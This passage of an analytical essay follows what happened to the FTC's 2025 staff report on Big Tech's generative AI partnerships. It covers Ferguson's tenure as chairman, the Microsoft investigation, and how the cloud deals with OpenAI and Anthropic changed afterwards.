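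Steidler was right that staff reported no violation, but the study did not test whether anyone had broken the law or harmed competition. Staff did find exclusivity terms, parity clauses and flows of confidential information between competing companies.

He also argued that AI competition was "alive and well". Google was trying to reach 500 million users with its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025 and overtake ChatGPT, and US companies had raised $178 billion in venture capital in 2024. Google's plans are good evidence of competition between chatbots, but little evidence of whether a start-up could get computing power, because Google has its own chips and data centres. Steidler described the $178 billion as going to US companies in general, not only those in AI. Heavy investment is also weak evidence against concerns about the partnerships, because they are themselves very large investments.

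No one defended the finished report as forcefully. Several advocacy groups had welcomed the study when it began. Public Knowledge said it looked forward to the results, and in Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*, director Barry Lynn said he was "thrilled" that the FTC had acted promptly. In American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024), Matt Stoller argued that large technology companies knew they could not buy the leading AI developers and were looking for other ways to influence them. This is close to Ferguson's concern about control. But all three groups commented a year before the report came out, so they could not say whether its evidence justified the disputed chapter.

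Thurrott's column *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*, published when the report appeared, agreed with its concerns and called them "rather obvious", because the cost and complexity of generative AI would probably help the biggest cloud providers expand their market power. That may be true, but those companies would have that advantage even if they had never invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

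Weber and Levesque made a more careful case for the report later in 2025. They acknowledged its limits and thought the partnerships had brought significant benefits for competition, but they wrote that the anonymised evidence gave the public "helpful insight" into "significant areas to watch". They therefore saw value in the chapter that Ferguson wanted readers to skip, though they did not answer his argument directly.

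In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the staff's many qualifications would limit the report's use as a basis for enforcement. The firm considered the dissenters' criticism of Big Tech perhaps equally important, because Ferguson and Holyoak would soon be part of the FTC's majority.

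## What became of the report and the deals after Khan left

Ferguson became chairman on 20 January 2025, three days after advising readers to skip part of the staff report. Under him the FTC has neither disowned the report nor built a case on it, and public reports show no lawsuit over any of the three partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic each now buy computing power from several large providers, which weakens Khan's claim about lock-in, but they have also promised those providers far more money than before.

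### A smaller Commission

Of the five commissioners who voted to release the report, only Ferguson remains. Khan left, President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025, and Holyoak later took a federal law enforcement job. By April 2026 the only members were Ferguson and Mark Meador, another Republican, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), an account of a Senate hearing. A Supreme Court ruling has since left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Department of Justice is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

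Ferguson was still chairman in October 2026, when Palomarez (2026) criticised him in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg* for proposing that companies disclose personalised pricing. In January 2025 Ferguson had dissented from FTC staff research on nearly the same subject. His objection to publishing early research was therefore a poor guide to what he would later do about personalised pricing, and the same could prove true of the AI partnerships.

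### What the FTC did with the report

In a speech on 30 January 2025, *A New Season at the FTC*, Holyoak (2025) called the report's information "valuable to policymakers, the Commission, and the American public" and said the FTC should keep studying the AI market. She wanted to know whether regulation, including privacy rules that limit the data available for training, kept new companies out. The questions FTC staff listed in the blog post published with the report were more about cloud contracts, such as the fees for moving data out and the effects of committed spending.

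The FTC's later AI study covered a different subject, companion chatbots. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in June that the FTC would publish a report on them, and that Ferguson expected it to give lawmakers evidence and inform the agency's enforcement. The chatbot study is also a 6(b) study, so Ferguson evidently still finds the method useful.

In a September 2025 speech in Seoul, Ferguson cited his own dissent but nothing from the staff report (Ferguson, 2025, *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). He said enforcers should identify specific conduct, gather evidence that it harms consumers or workers, and fit the remedy to that conduct. If they act too soon in a fast-moving industry, he argued, the market may "overtake our intervention and render it meaningless".

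But Ferguson also said that the markets for chips, data centres and electricity had to stay competitive, and that no firm should "gain dominance in an AI input" and use it to slow innovation. This is close to both Khan's worry about start-ups and the chapter he had told readers to skip. The main difference is that Ferguson was concerned with dominance of an input, however a company gained it, and Khan with partnerships.

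Ferguson was more specific in August 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and said the risk lay with monopolies in chips, energy and construction that could squeeze the developers. He cited the new models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing almost weekly. That is good evidence of rivalry among those four, but it does little to show whether a start-up could join them. Asked whether four or five large developers were enough, Ferguson did not give a number, but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, which would help newcomers if true.

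Ferguson has also grown warier of the AI developers. In 2025 he mostly described them as challengers to Big Tech. By September 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree on limits to development. This fits his long-held view that powerful companies use regulation to keep rivals out.

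### The White House review and the removed posts

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders, and to review investigations begun under Biden in case any rested on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had both dissented from that case in 2024, and Holyoak had objected that the FTC was punishing a company for a neutral tool that others might misuse.

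The Trump administration's plan did not directly apply to the staff report, which was neither an investigation of a suspected violation nor an order. The FTC could still have taken the report off its website, as it did with other work from Khan's time. In October 2025, Wired reported that three posts about AI were gone, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Two were about harm to consumers and disappeared in August. The third, removed in September, argued for AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can inspect. The administration's plan encouraged companies to release such models, so disagreement with the post does not easily explain its removal. The FTC had already deleted more than 300 posts in March, most of them from Khan's time.

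The blog post that accompanied the AI partnerships report was still online on 30 July 2026, including the "areas to watch" and a quotation from Khan. In August the FTC still listed both dissents among its statements on AI. Ferguson's FTC had an occasion to remove this material and had removed similar work before. It may have left the material up because Ferguson and Holyoak valued the study, or only because nobody got round to removing it.

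### The Microsoft investigation

The nearest thing to a follow-up is a separate investigation into whether Microsoft has broken the law, which began under Khan in late 2024. The White House review did not end it. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (February 2026) reported that the FTC had recently sent compulsory demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors.

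The investigation is mainly about software. Most of the questions to Microsoft were about licensing, as Fortune (2025) also reported. Competitors complain that Microsoft's licensing terms make Windows and Office more expensive or harder to use on other companies' clouds. If they are right, an ordinary business might stay with Azure to avoid the extra cost. That kind of lock-in affects Microsoft's software customers, but Khan's statement was most plausibly about AI developers.

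About a third of the questions in the 2024 demand were about AI, according to Bloomberg, and reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own projects after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft was the unnamed provider in the staff report whose executives objected to "double-spend[ing]", the FTC already has some evidence that an investment removed a potential competitor. That would be a stronger basis for a case than the possibility of a provider one day withholding chips, because the FTC could point to a project that existed and then stopped.

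The FTC also asked Microsoft about its shortage of computing power for customers. The answers might show how Microsoft divided its capacity, which could help settle whether start-ups lost out to OpenAI.

The demands to competitors address one of the 6(b) study's main weaknesses, which was that staff had heard only from the companies in the deals. Feiner (2026) reports in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that the demands generally run to more than 15 pages and cover the cost of entering Microsoft's markets, how companies bundle AI with other software, and documents on Microsoft's effect on competition. She describes no questions about OpenAI's contract, so even a successful case might never test Khan's claims.

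It is far from certain that the FTC will bring a case. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies tend to gather this sort of information early in an investigation. Feiner noted that the two commissioners could also end the investigation quietly, since there is no commissioner from the other party to object or tell the public. Microsoft said it was cooperating and that its practices promote competition.

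### Did scrutiny tighten?

A week after the report came out, Squire Patton Boggs predicted that the new administration would probably focus on the report's observations about Big Tech and "more closely scrutinize the AI sector". The firm called the report a "strong indicator" of how the agencies would view competition in AI.

The forecast was about half right. Ferguson kept up the pressure on large technology companies. The FTC widened the Microsoft investigation, continued its case against Amazon and appealed after losing its case against Meta. His warnings about chips and data centres also resemble the report's concern with inputs. But he has treated AI developers more gently than Khan did. Lima-Strong reported that he told senators in April 2026 that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". The cases against Amazon and Meta began before the report and are not about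 AI partnerships, so they are weak evidence that the report influenced anyone.

### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI, which was the best evidence of lock-in, ended four days after the FTC published the report. Microsoft announced on 21 January 2025 that OpenAI could get new computing capacity elsewhere, as long as Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. On the same day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres with Oracle and SoftBank that Holyoak put at over $500 billion.

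This supports Khan's claims about the past more than her claims about the future. OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission to buy computing power from anyone else, so the restriction had mattered. But Microsoft gave permission. It was short of capacity itself, so it probably gave up little by letting another company build what it could not.

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership as OpenAI reorganised its business as a conventional for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity and received a stake of about 27% in the company, worth around $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Within a week, it also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

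Microsoft's loss of its first-refusal right suggests less lock-in, but OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft. That commitment is less restrictive than exclusivity, because OpenAI can rent from anyone once it has met its obligation. But if Amazon offered a much better price, OpenAI could not simply move all its work there, because it would still owe Microsoft the money.

In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, much of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its contract with Amazon. In April Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again so that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Until then Microsoft had kept exclusive rights over the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

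Microsoft kept some advantages under the April terms. OpenAI's products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot or chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Khan's claim about sensitive information holds up better than her claim about lock-in, because Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology while OpenAI can take its business to Amazon.

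### Anthropic's growing list of suppliers

Anthropic already used Amazon and Google for computing, and it has since added Microsoft. In October 2025 it announced a deal, worth tens of billions of dollars, to use up to one million of Google's AI chips. The next month it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it.

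These deals make technical lock-in less likely because Anthropic now has reason to maintain software for Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could move some work to chips its engineers already know, but only if the other providers had spare capacity, which is far from guaranteed in a shortage.

Anthropic's obligation to Amazon has grown. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion beyond its earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. That averages more than $10 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion a year under the 2023 commitment. Ten years is also a long time in an industry where the best chip may change every year or two. On the other hand, the promised spending is about three times Amazon's maximum total investment, so most of it would have to come from Anthropic's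 customers or other investors. Google reportedly agreed the same month to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all wanted to supply Anthropic when it made these promises. This makes the staff's concern about developers' weak bargaining position less convincing in Anthropic's case, although three is still a small number of suppliers.

### Providers that back both sides

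Microsoft and Amazon now each have a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less reason to favour one over the other. If Microsoft denied Anthropic computing power to help OpenAI, it would lose a customer and hurt its investment in Anthropic.

A cloud provider that supplies two competing developers can learn how much computing each expects to need and when, which may make the information problem worse. Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models. Contracts and internal barriers may keep this information from the wrong people, but the staff left open the question of how providers share information internally, and it is more important now than when they asked it.

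Microsoft's smaller stake in OpenAI also affects its incentive to supply start-ups. In the earlier example of a start-up seeking chips, a provider with a 27% stake in its partner would gain $8.1 million by refusing but lose $10 million, so it would do slightly better to keep the start-up as a customer. Microsoft also gets a share of OpenAI's revenue, which could make refusing more profitable.

### Start-ups after the report

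The new contracts show that OpenAI and Anthropic can get enormous amounts of computing power, but provide much less evidence about whether smaller companies can. It is still unclear whether the deals add to the supply of computing power or take it from start-ups, and the FTC has published no figures on small customers' prices or waiting times.

In January 2025, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek seemed to match ChatGPT's quality at a fraction of the cost. Holyoak said this raised questions about what barriers to entry existed. If a company can build a competitive model with much less computing power, a cloud provider can do less damage by withholding it. But DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund with its own stock of chips, so it did not have to rent them from Amazon or Microsoft, as some start-ups do.

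In a *New York Times* essay that February, Khan instead argued that DeepSeek's success showed the danger of protecting large US technology companies from competition, because dominance had made them slower to innovate. The essay continued her general case against those companies. When Gizmodo asked that autumn about the deleted AI posts, her spokesperson said she had no comment.
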